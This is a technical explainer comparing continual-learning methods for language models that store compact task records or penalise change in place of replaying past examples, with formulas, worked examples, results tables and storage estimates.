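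## Can past tasks be stored in a more compact form than examples?

Yes, a frozen model can store a past task as a single learned vector of about 8 KB, while 100 text examples take 200 KB. But compact records have outperformed example replay most clearly when the replay buffer was very small, and most of them work only with the exact model that produced them.

### Storing corrections instead of examples

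MIITA, the method of Li and colleagues, never changes the model's weights. For each training example, it records how the model's final hidden state should have moved to make the right answer more likely. It then applies similar moves to new questions.

Let W be the output matrix that turns the final hidden state into token scores, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. For an example whose answer has n tokens, the correction is

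$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} W^{\top}\,(e_{y_t} - p_t)$$

where p_t holds the model's probabilities at position t, and e_{y_t} is 1 for the right token and 0 for every other. Each term is the right token's row minus the average of all rows, weighted by the model's probabilities. A small step in this direction lowers the loss on the example faster than an equally small step in any other direction.

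Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, A and B, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hidden state is (1, 0). The model gives A a probability of 73% and B 27%. If the correct token is B, the correction is (−0.73, 0.73). Scaled to length 1, it is (−0.71, 0.71). Adding half of the scaled correction to the hidden state raises B's probability to 43%.

MIITA builds its memory as follows:

1. Compute the correction for a training example and scale it to length 1.
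2. Average the hidden states of the question to get a key, which later helps to find the correction.
3. Compare the correction with the stored ones. If the closest is within about 32 degrees, average the two. Otherwise, store the new one separately.
4. After a merge, keep the new key only if it differs enough from the keys already attached to that correction.
5. If the memory exceeds its budget, drop redundant keys, then merge the most similar corrections, then delete those that represent few examples or closely resemble others.

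When a question arrives, MIITA looks for corrections whose keys resemble the question and that would make the model more certain of its next token. It uses certainty because the right answer is unknown. It averages the best four corrections and adds the result to the final hidden state while the model writes its answer. The effect of this averaged correction weakens as the hidden state moves away from its value at the start of the answer, and MIITA discards the average afterwards.

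### Results under a tight budget

The table gives fuller results for the earlier test, which used 15 instruction-following tasks from the SuperNI benchmark and limited storage to 1% of the stream's bytes. Scores measure the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers. DKVB stores no examples and updates only parts of a small lookup table inside the model.

| Method | Qwen3-0.6B: final average | Backward transfer | Qwen3-4B: final average | Backward transfer |
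|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 31.2 | −8.9 | 34.2 | −8.0 |
| Continual-T0 replay | 30.4 | −10.8 | 42.7 | −8.4 |
| FOREVER | 32.8 | −10.0 | 44.0 | −8.1 |
| DKVB | 37.9 | −6.7 | 44.8 | −6.1 |
| MIITA | 40.6 | −4.9 | 48.2 | −4.3 |

MIITA also led on three other streams, beating FOREVER by 7 to 17 points with the smaller model. MIITA never changes the model's weights, so the remaining forgetting must come from its memory. Merging can make a correction less precise, deletion can remove it, and a larger memory gives MIITA more chances to pick the wrong correction.

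Li and colleagues then varied the memory budget on SuperNI with Qwen3-0.6B. MIITA continued to perform well at budgets between 0.1% and 2%, while the performance of both replay methods dropped sharply. FOREVER overtook MIITA only when memory was practically unlimited, which is closer to most owners' situation.

The comparison may also understate how well replay works at small storage budgets. In its developers' own test on 15 text generation tasks, FOREVER scored 42.1 with 2% of the data stored, compared with MIITA's 40.6 at 1%, although the training settings probably differed.

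MIITA saves space only by merging. A correction for Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 numbers and takes up 2 KB at 16 bits each, as much as a 500-token example, and its key takes up another 2 KB.

Merging examples by correction groups them differently from merging them by meaning. Li and colleagues compared pairs of training examples and found a correlation of only 0.18 between the similarity of the texts and the similarity of their corrections. Two similar product reviews can need opposite corrections if the model rates one too high and the other too low. A review and a news article can need the same correction if the model answers both with a sentence instead of a label.

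The score depends heavily on which corrections are chosen. Choosing at random scored 28.9, below plain LoRA. Choosing by keys alone scored 36.2, and choosing by the model's uncertainty alone scored 34.7. Using the right answer to choose, which is impossible in practice, scored 47.3, almost seven points more than MIITA's own way of choosing.

A correction also loses the order of the answer's tokens, because it averages over them. It can push the model towards a label or style, but it cannot make it produce a specific ten-digit customer number. Li and colleagues acknowledge that MIITA cannot supply skills or knowledge that the frozen model lacks.

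### One learned token per task

*TokMem* (Wu, Hao and Mou, 2025) stores each task as one new token in the model's vocabulary and trains only the vector that represents this token. The token sits between the question and the answer. The model learns to predict it after a question of that kind and to write the right answer after it, so new questions don't need task labels.

The vectors of new tokens tend to grow longer than those of old ones, which makes the model choose the new tokens too often. TokMem corrects this by rescaling each new vector to the average length of the old ones. With 1,000 tasks, Llama 3.1 8B still chose the right token for 97.5% of questions.

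A single learned token can store only a limited amount of text. Wu and colleagues tested this by training tokens to reproduce passages of fan fiction. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely choices that would leave the model just as unsure about the next token, so 1 means complete certainty. With one learned token, perplexity was 3.3 on 1,024 tokens of text and 12.3 on 4,096. With five learned tokens, it was 1.03 and 1.9.

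*UniMem* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the token only to recognise the task. It stores how to do the task in a separate set of learned vectors, which every layer of the frozen model can read. For Llama 3.2 3B, each task takes 60,444 numbers, or 121 KB at 16 bits per number.

The two papers reach different conclusions about replay. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of written tasks, and scored the model's answers by their overlap with reference answers. Wu and colleagues report the 1,000-task figures, and Xia and colleagues report the 100-task figures.

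| Method | After 1,000 tasks | After 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 29.5 | 53.2 |
| Similar examples added to the prompt | 42.6 | 56.7 |
| LoRA without replay | 61.6 | – |
| LoRA with replay | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| TokMem | 64.8 | 59.7 |
| UniMem | – | 64.5 |

The size of the replay buffer probably explains part of the difference. Wu and colleagues limited replay to 500 examples for up to 1,000 tasks. Those examples take up about 1 MB as text, compared with 8 MB for their 1,000 tokens at 16 bits, yet replay scored only 1.2 points lower. Xia and colleagues used all earlier training data for replay, which scored 2.8 points higher than TokMem. TokMem also had to discover the tasks itself, which may have lowered its score. After 100 tasks, UniMem scored higher than replay on both Llama models but 1.3 points lower on Qwen3-8B.

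UniMem's storage grows with the number of distinct tasks. It first stores unfamiliar questions and their answers as text, and retrieves similar ones to help with new questions. When enough of them form a cluster, it trains a new record on them. In a test with 100 new tasks, UniMem created 76 records. Ten rare tasks stayed as text, and several others shared a record with a similar task.

### Compressed memory banks

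Other methods store documents rather than tasks, so that a model can answer questions about recent news without retraining. *CMT* (Li, Sun and colleagues) compresses each document into a few vectors and stores them in a memory bank, which gains one entry per document. When a question arrives, a separate network combines the relevant vectors and passes the result to the frozen model.

In *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Katraouras and Rafailidis (2026) reduce the size of each entry with a method called MBC. It replaces every vector in a document's entry with the number of the nearest vector in a shared codebook of 512 vectors, which is learned in advance. The table compares MBC with MAC, an earlier method that stores the vectors themselves, on Llama 2 7B and a set of news articles.

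| Documents stored | MAC | MBC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87.6 MB | 8.0 MB |
| 800 | 350.3 MB | 8.2 MB |
| 1,600 | 700.5 MB | 8.3 MB |

Almost all of MBC's 8 MB is the codebook. Each additional document adds about 0.2 KB, so the bank still grows, but about 2,000 times more slowly than MAC's.

Storing 1,600 documents as text would take up even less space, 3.2 MB at 2 KB each. MBC's bank becomes smaller than the text only after about 4,600 documents. MBC also needs trained networks with 2.4 billion weights to write and read its bank. If these weights count towards storage, they add 4.7 GB and raise the break-even point to about 2.6 million documents.

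MBC loses much of each document's content. Its reported sizes are consistent with storing each passage as 24 codebook numbers, each selecting one of 512 vectors, which amounts to at most 27 bytes. On questions about the stored news articles, MBC gave exactly the right answer 16.0% of the time, compared with 14.0% for MAC. MBC also trains an adapter for the model, which may account for some of the difference. After 1,400 more documents, MBC kept 96% of its low score on the first 200.

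### Keeping the text and reading it at answer time

A model's owner can also leave it unchanged, store examples as text, and add the most similar ones to the prompt when a question arrives. This avoids training but saves no storage compared with replay, and finding the right examples gets harder as tasks accumulate. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the search program found examples of the right task for 99.6% of questions with 10 tasks, but for only 79.7% with 1,000. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 63.8 to 42.6, although part of that drop reflects harder tasks. With 1,000 tasks, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored lower with the retrieved examples (34.7) than with no examples (38.5).

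Retrieval also adds computing to every answer. If the prompt includes three examples per question, processing them for 200,000 questions takes about as much computing as the earlier fine-tuning run on all eight TRACE tasks.

Summaries take up less space than examples, but small models make poor use of them. In Li and colleagues' tests of MIITA, a method called CIS kept written summaries of past tasks within the 1% budget. On SuperNI, CIS scored 26.5 with Qwen3-0.6B, which was lower than plain LoRA, but 38.4 with Qwen3-4B, which was higher than plain LoRA.

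Summaries can also get worse when a model keeps rewriting them. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 went through 19 grid puzzles ten times and revised its notes after each one. The puzzles belonged to six families, but the notes ended up describing a single strategy. On a new puzzle that needed a different strategy, the model succeeded in all ten attempts without the notes and in none with them. This example was chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Keeping the original examples would at least make it possible to rebuild the notes.

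### How the records compare in size

The table gives sizes for a model with eight billion weights and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, with each number stored in 16 bits, except in the MBC row, which uses the sizes measured for Llama 2 7B.

| Record | Size | Text examples that fit in the same space | Storage grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIITA correction and one key | 16 KB | 8 | Distinct corrections, up to the budget |
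| TokMem token | 8 KB | 4 | Tasks |
| UniMem record | 139 KB | 70 | Distinct tasks |
| MBC entry | 0.2 KB, plus an 8 MB codebook | 0.1 | Documents |
| Rank-16 adapter | 34 MB | 16,800 | Tasks |

For 10,000 tasks, TokMem would need 80 MB, compared with 2 GB for storing 100 text examples per task. That saving rarely matters on a server. It is more useful that the owner can add a task without training on the old ones again, which avoids the quadratic growth in training compute described earlier.

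But the owner may still have to keep the original text. A learned token or correction works only with the model that produced it, because another model's hidden states have different meanings. An owner who switches to a newer model can train it on stored examples, but would also need those examples to remake all the compact records.

### One fixed set of general texts

Replay can also use the same general texts every time instead of examples from past tasks. In *GeRe*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) mixed the same 1,000 texts from a public pretraining collection into the training data for each of 15 classification and question-answering tasks. Each text is at most 562 tokens long, so together they take up at most 2.2 MB, however many tasks follow. The number of texts replayed per task also stays fixed, so total training compute grows only in proportion to the number of tasks.

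GeRe uses these texts to hold the model's final hidden state roughly in place:

1. Run the original model on the texts and record the final hidden state at every position.
2. For each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, compute the mean and standard deviation over all the texts.
3. Label each recorded value as high if it is more than one standard deviation above the mean, low if it is more than one below, and neutral otherwise.
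4. During fine-tuning, penalise a value only if it leaves its original range.

If the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, a value that started at 1.4 can fall to 1.1 without a penalty. If it falls to 0.7, the penalty is 0.3, its distance below 1. The recorded hidden states take up about 4.6 GB at 16 bits, but this doesn't grow with the number of tasks either. With LoRA, the owner can switch off the adapter and recompute the hidden states instead of storing them.

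Zhang and colleagues tested GeRe on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 66.5 on the knowledge test MMLU before any fine-tuning.

| Training | Full fine-tuning: MMLU | Full fine-tuning: 15 tasks | LoRA: MMLU | LoRA: 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 38.3 | 37.5 | 55.8 | 73.4 |
| General texts, next-token loss | 50.5 | 39.3 | 58.7 | 75.5 |
| General texts, with KL penalty | 51.0 | 42.0 | 61.0 | 74.8 |
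| General texts, with GeRe's penalty | 60.8 | 74.5 | 65.3 | 75.1 |
| Joint training | – | 81.0 | – | 80.3 |

With full fine-tuning, GeRe's penalty almost doubled the average on the 15 tasks, although the model never saw an old task again. A simpler penalty on any change to the hidden state raised the average to 72.6, so most of the gain comes from constraining the hidden state at all. With LoRA, there was little forgetting to prevent, and GeRe mainly protected general knowledge. A stronger penalty raised MMLU by another point but lowered the task average to 64.4, probably because it kept the adapter from learning the tasks.

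Some of the forgetting may have been a loss of general skills, which would explain why general texts help. After the model learned COPA, whose instructions don't list the possible answers, its accuracy fell on two earlier tasks that do list them. Accuracy recovered once later tasks used the usual format, so the model had not lost what it knew about those two tasks.

Zhang and colleagues did not test replay of examples from the old tasks under the same conditions, so their results don't show whether 1,000 general texts can replace a buffer of past examples. General texts are unlikely to protect arbitrary facts, such as customer numbers, because the texts don't contain them.

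## Do methods that keep no past examples avoid the growth?

Some of them do. A method that penalises changes to the model can keep its storage constant as tasks accumulate, but the model may become less and less able to learn new ones. When a method gives each task its own parameters, the model tends to forget less, but storage grows with every adapter or prompt added. Many of these methods also require knowing which task a question belongs to.

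### One prompt per task

The surest way to prevent forgetting is never to change anything an old task relies on. *Progressive Prompts* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) freezes the whole model and trains a soft prompt for each task, which is a short run of learned vectors placed before the input like extra words.

For task 1, the model reads the prompt P₁ and then the question. For task 2, it reads a new prompt P₂, then P₁, then the question, and training changes only P₂. A question from task k always gets the same k prompts as when the model learned that task, so later tasks can't affect the answer. New tasks can still use what the older prompts contain.

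In the test on 15 tasks with T5-Large, each task's prompt had ten vectors of 1,024 numbers, which take up 20 KB at 16 bits per number, as much as ten text examples. The prompts also make every input longer. By task 100, the model would process 1,000 prompt vectors before the question, twice the length of a 500-token example. Training therefore gets slower with each task, and the total number of prompt vectors the model processes grows with the square of the number of tasks.

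Progressive Prompts also needs to be given the task of every question, which is an advantage in comparisons. In tests with BERT on five large classification datasets, it reached 77.9%, compared with 76.3% for IDBR, the best replay method. But BERT had a separate output layer for each task, so it never had to choose between a news topic and a star rating. The task labels also help explain why the method scored above joint training on the 15 T5 tasks. Fifteen models, each fine-tuned on a single task, also scored above joint training.

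### Adapters at right angles

In *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) present O-LoRA, which trains a new LoRA adapter for each task and freezes the earlier ones. O-LoRA uses every adapter for every question, so it doesn't need a task label. This also means that a new adapter could worsen the answers to questions from old tasks.

To limit this, O-LoRA constrains the direction of the new adapter's changes. An adapter adds BA to a weight matrix, and the columns of B are the directions in which it can move the layer's output. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (2025) writes O-LoRA's constraint for task t in this form:

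$$B_i^{\top} B_t = 0 \quad \text{for every earlier task } i$$

Training enforces orthogonality approximately, by adding the sum of the squared entries of each BᵢᵀB_t to the loss. Suppose a layer has two outputs and the old adapter moves them along (1, 0). If a new adapter moves them along (0.6, 0.8), the dot product of the two directions is 0.6 and the penalty is 0.36. If it moves them along (0, 1), the penalty is zero.

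O-LoRA's reasoning resembles GEM's, which compares each training step with the gradients of old tasks. A small step at right angles to an old task's gradient barely changes that task's loss. GEM computes the gradient from stored examples, while O-LoRA assumes that it lies in the directions the old adapter used. This assumption is only approximate, because an old task's answers also depend on parts of the model that its adapter did not change.

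With T5-Large on the 15-task stream, the constraint raised the score of separate adapters from 61.2 to 69.6. Wang and colleagues' replay baseline scored 54.2, but it fine-tuned the whole model rather than an adapter. Replay with a LoRA adapter did about as well as O-LoRA in the comparison described earlier.

O-LoRA also protected general knowledge. A LLaMA model with seven billion weights scored 37.5% on MMLU before it learned the short classification stream. Its score fell to 23.3%, no better than guessing, with one shared adapter and to 33.6% with O-LoRA.

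Two things could make O-LoRA harder to use on a long stream. Wang and colleagues varied the penalty weight between 0.02 and 5 for different tasks and orders, and an owner with no old data would find it hard to choose a weight because that requires testing the model on old tasks. The method can also run out of directions, since a layer with 4,096 outputs has room for only 256 rank-16 adapters at right angles to one another, after which new adapters must overlap with old ones. Rank-2 adapters would raise that limit to 2,048 tasks. On the short stream, a smaller T5 model scored 73.0 with rank 2 and 74.2 with rank 16. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that O-LoRA needs further testing on streams of hundreds of tasks.

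### Merging adapters into the model

Merging all the adapters into the base weights keeps the model the same size. With O-LoRA, this stops the growth only in the model that answers questions, because training on later tasks still requires the B matrices from earlier ones to enforce the orthogonality constraint. For a model with eight billion weights and rank-16 adapters, these matrices take up 17 MB per task, half the size of the adapter, and reach 4.3 GB when no unused directions remain.

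*Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (Hickok, 2025) merges each adapter into the model after its task and then discards it, so adapters don't accumulate. Hickok tested merging with replay on an image model that learned 20 tasks in turn. When the model had to retain only those 20 tasks, full fine-tuning beat merged adapters until replay fell to about one old example for every four new ones. At one for every ten, the performance of full fine-tuning collapsed and merged adapters did better. A low-rank adapter limits how much the model can change, which limits both learning and forgetting.

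Merging adapters without replay is not enough to prevent forgetting over a long stream of tasks. In the earlier 100-task test, Qwen3-4B forgot nearly everything with merged adapters alone.

Keeping adapters separate has a privacy advantage. If a customer demands erasure of the data behind one task, the owner can delete that task's adapter without retraining the others, provided each adapter was trained on its own. In O-LoRA, later adapters are trained with the earlier ones active, so deleting an earlier adapter may leave traces of it in the later ones.

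### Penalties on weights

Elastic weight consolidation uses a single set of weights for all tasks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed it partly because replay would need stored memories in proportion to the number of tasks. When the model learns task B after task A, it minimises

$$L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left[F_1 (w_1 - a_1)^2 + F_2 (w_2 - a_2)^2 + \dots\right]$$

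Here L_new is the loss on task B, w_i is the current value of weight i, a_i is its value after task A, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. F_i measures how much task A depends on weight i. It is the weight's entry in the Fisher information matrix, which the owner computes from squared gradients on task A's data. Near a minimum of task A's loss, F_i measures how sharply that loss rises when the weight moves.

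In the two-weight model from earlier, the old task requires w₁ = 0 and does not depend on w₂, so the importance values are 1 and 0. The penalty is then λ/2 × w₁², which equals the loss on the old example. Training ends at (0, 1), as it did with replay.

The penalty fails when the old task depends on a combination of weights. Suppose the old example has input (1, 1) and target 0, which requires w₁ + w₂ = 0, and the new one has input (1, 0) and target 1. The point (1, −1) solves both, and replay finds it. Elastic weight consolidation gives both weights an importance of 1 and has no record that they can safely move in opposite directions. It ends as follows:

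| Penalty strength λ | Final weights | Error on old task | Error on new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.91, 0) | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | (0.09, 0) | 0.09 | 0.91 |

Ning and colleagues found the same trade-off in Gemma-2 9B on the TRACE tasks. With λ = 100, the model averaged 58.4 on tasks it had just learned and kept 90% of that to the end. With λ = 10,000, it kept 99% but averaged only 41.2 on tasks it had just learned.

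The storage doesn't have to grow, because the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself a quadratic penalty. If one task pulls a weight towards 1 with importance 3 and another pulls it towards 5 with importance 1, then

$$3(\theta-1)^2 + (\theta-5)^2 = 4(\theta-2)^2 + 12$$

The constant 12 has no effect on training, so the owner needs only the combined importance, 4, and the combined target, 2. *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation* (2017) argues that a single penalty centred on the latest weights is also more accurate. Those weights already reflect the penalty for the first task, so adding a separate penalty for each task counts the early tasks twice. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes an online version of this approach that keeps only the last task's weights and one running set of importance values.

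Storage then stays at two numbers per trainable weight. But if the importance values accumulate across tasks, each new task makes the weights harder to change. Letting old values fade reduces this effect but causes more forgetting.

The method's accuracy relative to replay varies a lot between tests. In Wang and colleagues' test on the 15-task stream, it scored 45.1, compared with 54.2 for replay. On TRACE, it came within a point of replay that used 2% of the old data. In Kirkpatrick and colleagues' own test on Atari games, their agents learned several games in turn, while ordinary training never got past one. But their agents also kept a short-term replay buffer and some extra weights for each game, so the test is weak evidence that the method can do without stored examples.

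### Penalties on features

Ning and colleagues argue against protecting individual weights, because each one serves many unrelated purposes. In Gemma-2 9B, they found that the median neuron contributes to between 500 and 1,350 features, depending on the layer. Protecting the neurons that matter for one task constrained another task's features 91% to 96% as much as the first task's own features.

They use a sparse autoencoder to find a better unit. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's hidden state from a few active features, out of a much larger set. Each feature tends to respond to a single concept. Their autoencoders have 16,384 features at each of three layers. The version of the method that keeps no past data works as follows:

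1. Run the original model on the new task's examples and measure how strongly each feature responds. Scale the results so that the strongest feature scores 1.
2. Raise the scores of features that closely resemble the strong ones, up to a maximum of 1.
3. During training, run the current model and the original model on the same new examples and measure the average change in each feature, called its drift.
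4. Penalise drift above a set limit, mostly in features with low scores.
5. Penalise features with high scores if they drift too little.

Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a feature with a score of 1 has to drift by at least 0.4. A feature with a score of 0 that drifts by 0.3 gets a penalty of (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04, and a feature with a score of 1 that drifts by 0.2 gets (0.4 − 0.2)² = 0.04. Step 5 pushes training to make changes where the task needs them. In a single run, the limit alone raised the final average from 35.1 to 48.0, and both penalties together raised it to 53.8.

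The method confines each new task to that task's own features but doesn't record which features earlier tasks used, so a new task can still overwrite an earlier one that relies on the same feature. The scores take up 197 KB per task, but training uses them only while the model learns that task. They can be deleted afterwards, so storage need not grow.

The table shows the results on the eight TRACE tasks with Gemma-2 9B, averaged over three runs.

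| Method | Final average | Backward transfer | Average score just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 37.9 | −18.5 | 56.4 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.4 | −6.0 | 58.4 |
| Replay, 2% of each past task | 53.4 | −4.4 | 57.7 |
| Feature penalty, no past data | 53.9 | −4.1 | 58.0 |
| Replay, 10% of each past task | 54.2 | −3.6 | 57.6 |
| Feature penalty, stored hidden states | 55.9 | −1.2 | 57.0 |
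| O-LoRA | 62.7 | −2.1 | 64.8 |

The feature penalty, which uses no past data, scored between the two replay baselines, but these differences were smaller than the variation between runs. Elastic weight consolidation was also too close to them to distinguish with confidence. On this stream, a method with constant storage did about as well as replay with 100 to 500 stored examples per task.

O-LoRA scored 8.5 points higher than 10% replay, but about seven of those points came from learning each task better initially. It gave every task a fresh rank-32 adapter, while the other methods trained one rank-256 adapter throughout. Replay might therefore close much of the gap if it also used fresh adapters, but Ning and colleagues did not test this.

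O-LoRA's advantage disappeared on ten biomedical tasks. It scored 50.9, compared with 48.2 for no protection and 50.1 for the feature penalty without past data. Adding stored hidden states raised the feature penalty's score by almost 12 points, to 62.0. Related tasks probably need to change the model in similar directions, which O-LoRA discourages. Its average score just after learning a task was 57.6, compared with 66.7 without protection. Ning and colleagues did not test ordinary replay on these tasks.

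The feature penalty requires a good sparse autoencoder for the model. The public ones for Llama 3.1 8B captured only about 57% of the variation in its hidden states on the researchers' data, so the researchers trained their own. They also chose the strength of the penalties using validation examples from the TRACE tasks, which a model's owner would not have for future tasks. However, the same settings also worked on the biomedical stream, where the method beat elastic weight consolidation by 2.4 points.

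### Compressing the adapters

If separate adapters work well but take up too much space, an owner can try compressing them. Mandivarapu (2025), in *COLA*, trains a LoRA adapter for each task on the small language model GPT-2, then uses an autoencoder to compress the adapter's weights into a code of 50 numbers. The owner stores the decoder, which rebuilds each adapter from its code, and the codes themselves, which take about 100 bytes per task at 16 bits per number.

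The decoder may hold most of the information. If it turns 50 numbers directly into 100,000 adapter weights, it needs about five million weights of its own, as many as 50 adapters. With 50 tasks or fewer, it could in principle store each adapter whole, which would save no storage. The four dialogue datasets in the test cover 37 domains, too few to show whether the codes would still work for hundreds of tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about what grows, because its method has one decoder for all tasks but its storage comparison counts decoder weights for every task.

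COLA understood users better than replay did but made more mistakes in its replies:

| Measure | Replay | COLA | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's intent recognised (%) | 82.4 | 89.9 | 93.5 |
| All the user's requirements tracked correctly (%) | 30.3 | 34.9 | 47.3 |
| Required details missing or wrong in replies (%) | 16.1 | 32.6 | 11.5 |
| Overlap with reference replies | 17.9 | 16.3 | 22.5 |

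When a question arrives without a task label, COLA rebuilds every adapter, runs the model with each one, and uses the adapter with which the model assigns the question the highest probability. With 1,000 tasks, it would have to run the model 1,000 times before starting to answer.

Another approach is to make each new adapter smaller than the last. Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Representations for Parameter-Free Retrieval in Continual Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Models*, tested this on image models, on the assumption that later tasks add less and less new information. The rank of the adapter for task m is

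$$r_m = r_1\, e^{-\alpha (m-1)}$$

The ranks form a geometric series, so their sum can't exceed r₁ / (1 − e^(−α)). If the first adapter has rank r₁ = 10 and α = 0.05, the total rank stays below 206 however many tasks follow. On 100 image classes divided into 20 tasks, the shrinking adapters reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for adapters of constant rank.

But the formula gives a rank below 1 from task 48 onwards, so the bound holds only because later tasks get practically no adapter. A test on twenty tasks drawn from one set of images doesn't show whether those later tasks need an adapter.

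The adapters were also the smaller part of the storage. To choose an adapter without a task label, the method keeps a statistical description of how each task's images look to the adapted model. These descriptions take up to 46 MB per task, about 160 times as much as a rank-4 adapter. In the 20-task budget, they accounted for 960 MB of the 1,019 MB maximum, and their total size grows in proportion to the number of tasks. The paper proposes simpler statistics to reduce this.

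Choosing the adapter also takes one run of the model for each task. For 16 images, this took 0.16 seconds with three tasks and 1.64 seconds with 25. The choice is most accurate when it is made by a vote across a batch of inputs from the same task. On one benchmark, the method chose the right adapter for 98% of batches of 32 images, but only 66% of single images. Chat users usually ask one question at a time, which is the harder case.

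### What 1,000 tasks would need

The table shows the storage these methods need for a model with eight billion weights, 32 layers and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. Sizes are at 16 bits per number and exclude the adapter in use. The replay row is based on 100 examples of 500 tokens per task.

| Method | Stored after 1,000 tasks | Needs a task label to answer? | Main difficulty on a long stream |
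|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of text | 200 MB | No | Training on old examples |
| Separate rank-16 adapters | 34 GB | Yes, or one run per adapter | Finding the right adapter |
| O-LoRA, merged | 4.3 GB | No | No free directions after 256 tasks |
| Progressive Prompts | 82 MB | Yes | 10,000 extra vectors per question |
| Elastic weight consolidation, one adapter | 67 MB, constant | No | Weights become harder to move |
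| Feature penalty, no past data | 0.8 GB, constant | No | Tasks that share features |

Storage is a poor reason to choose between these methods, since even the largest entry fits on an ordinary drive. Compared with replay, they save more on training than on storage. Ning and colleagues found that a training step took 5% longer with O-LoRA, 6% longer with elastic weight consolidation and 11% longer with the feature penalty. At the prices used earlier, the feature penalty would raise the cost of training on 1,000 tasks from $320 to about $355, while replay at a ratio of 1:2 would raise it to $480.
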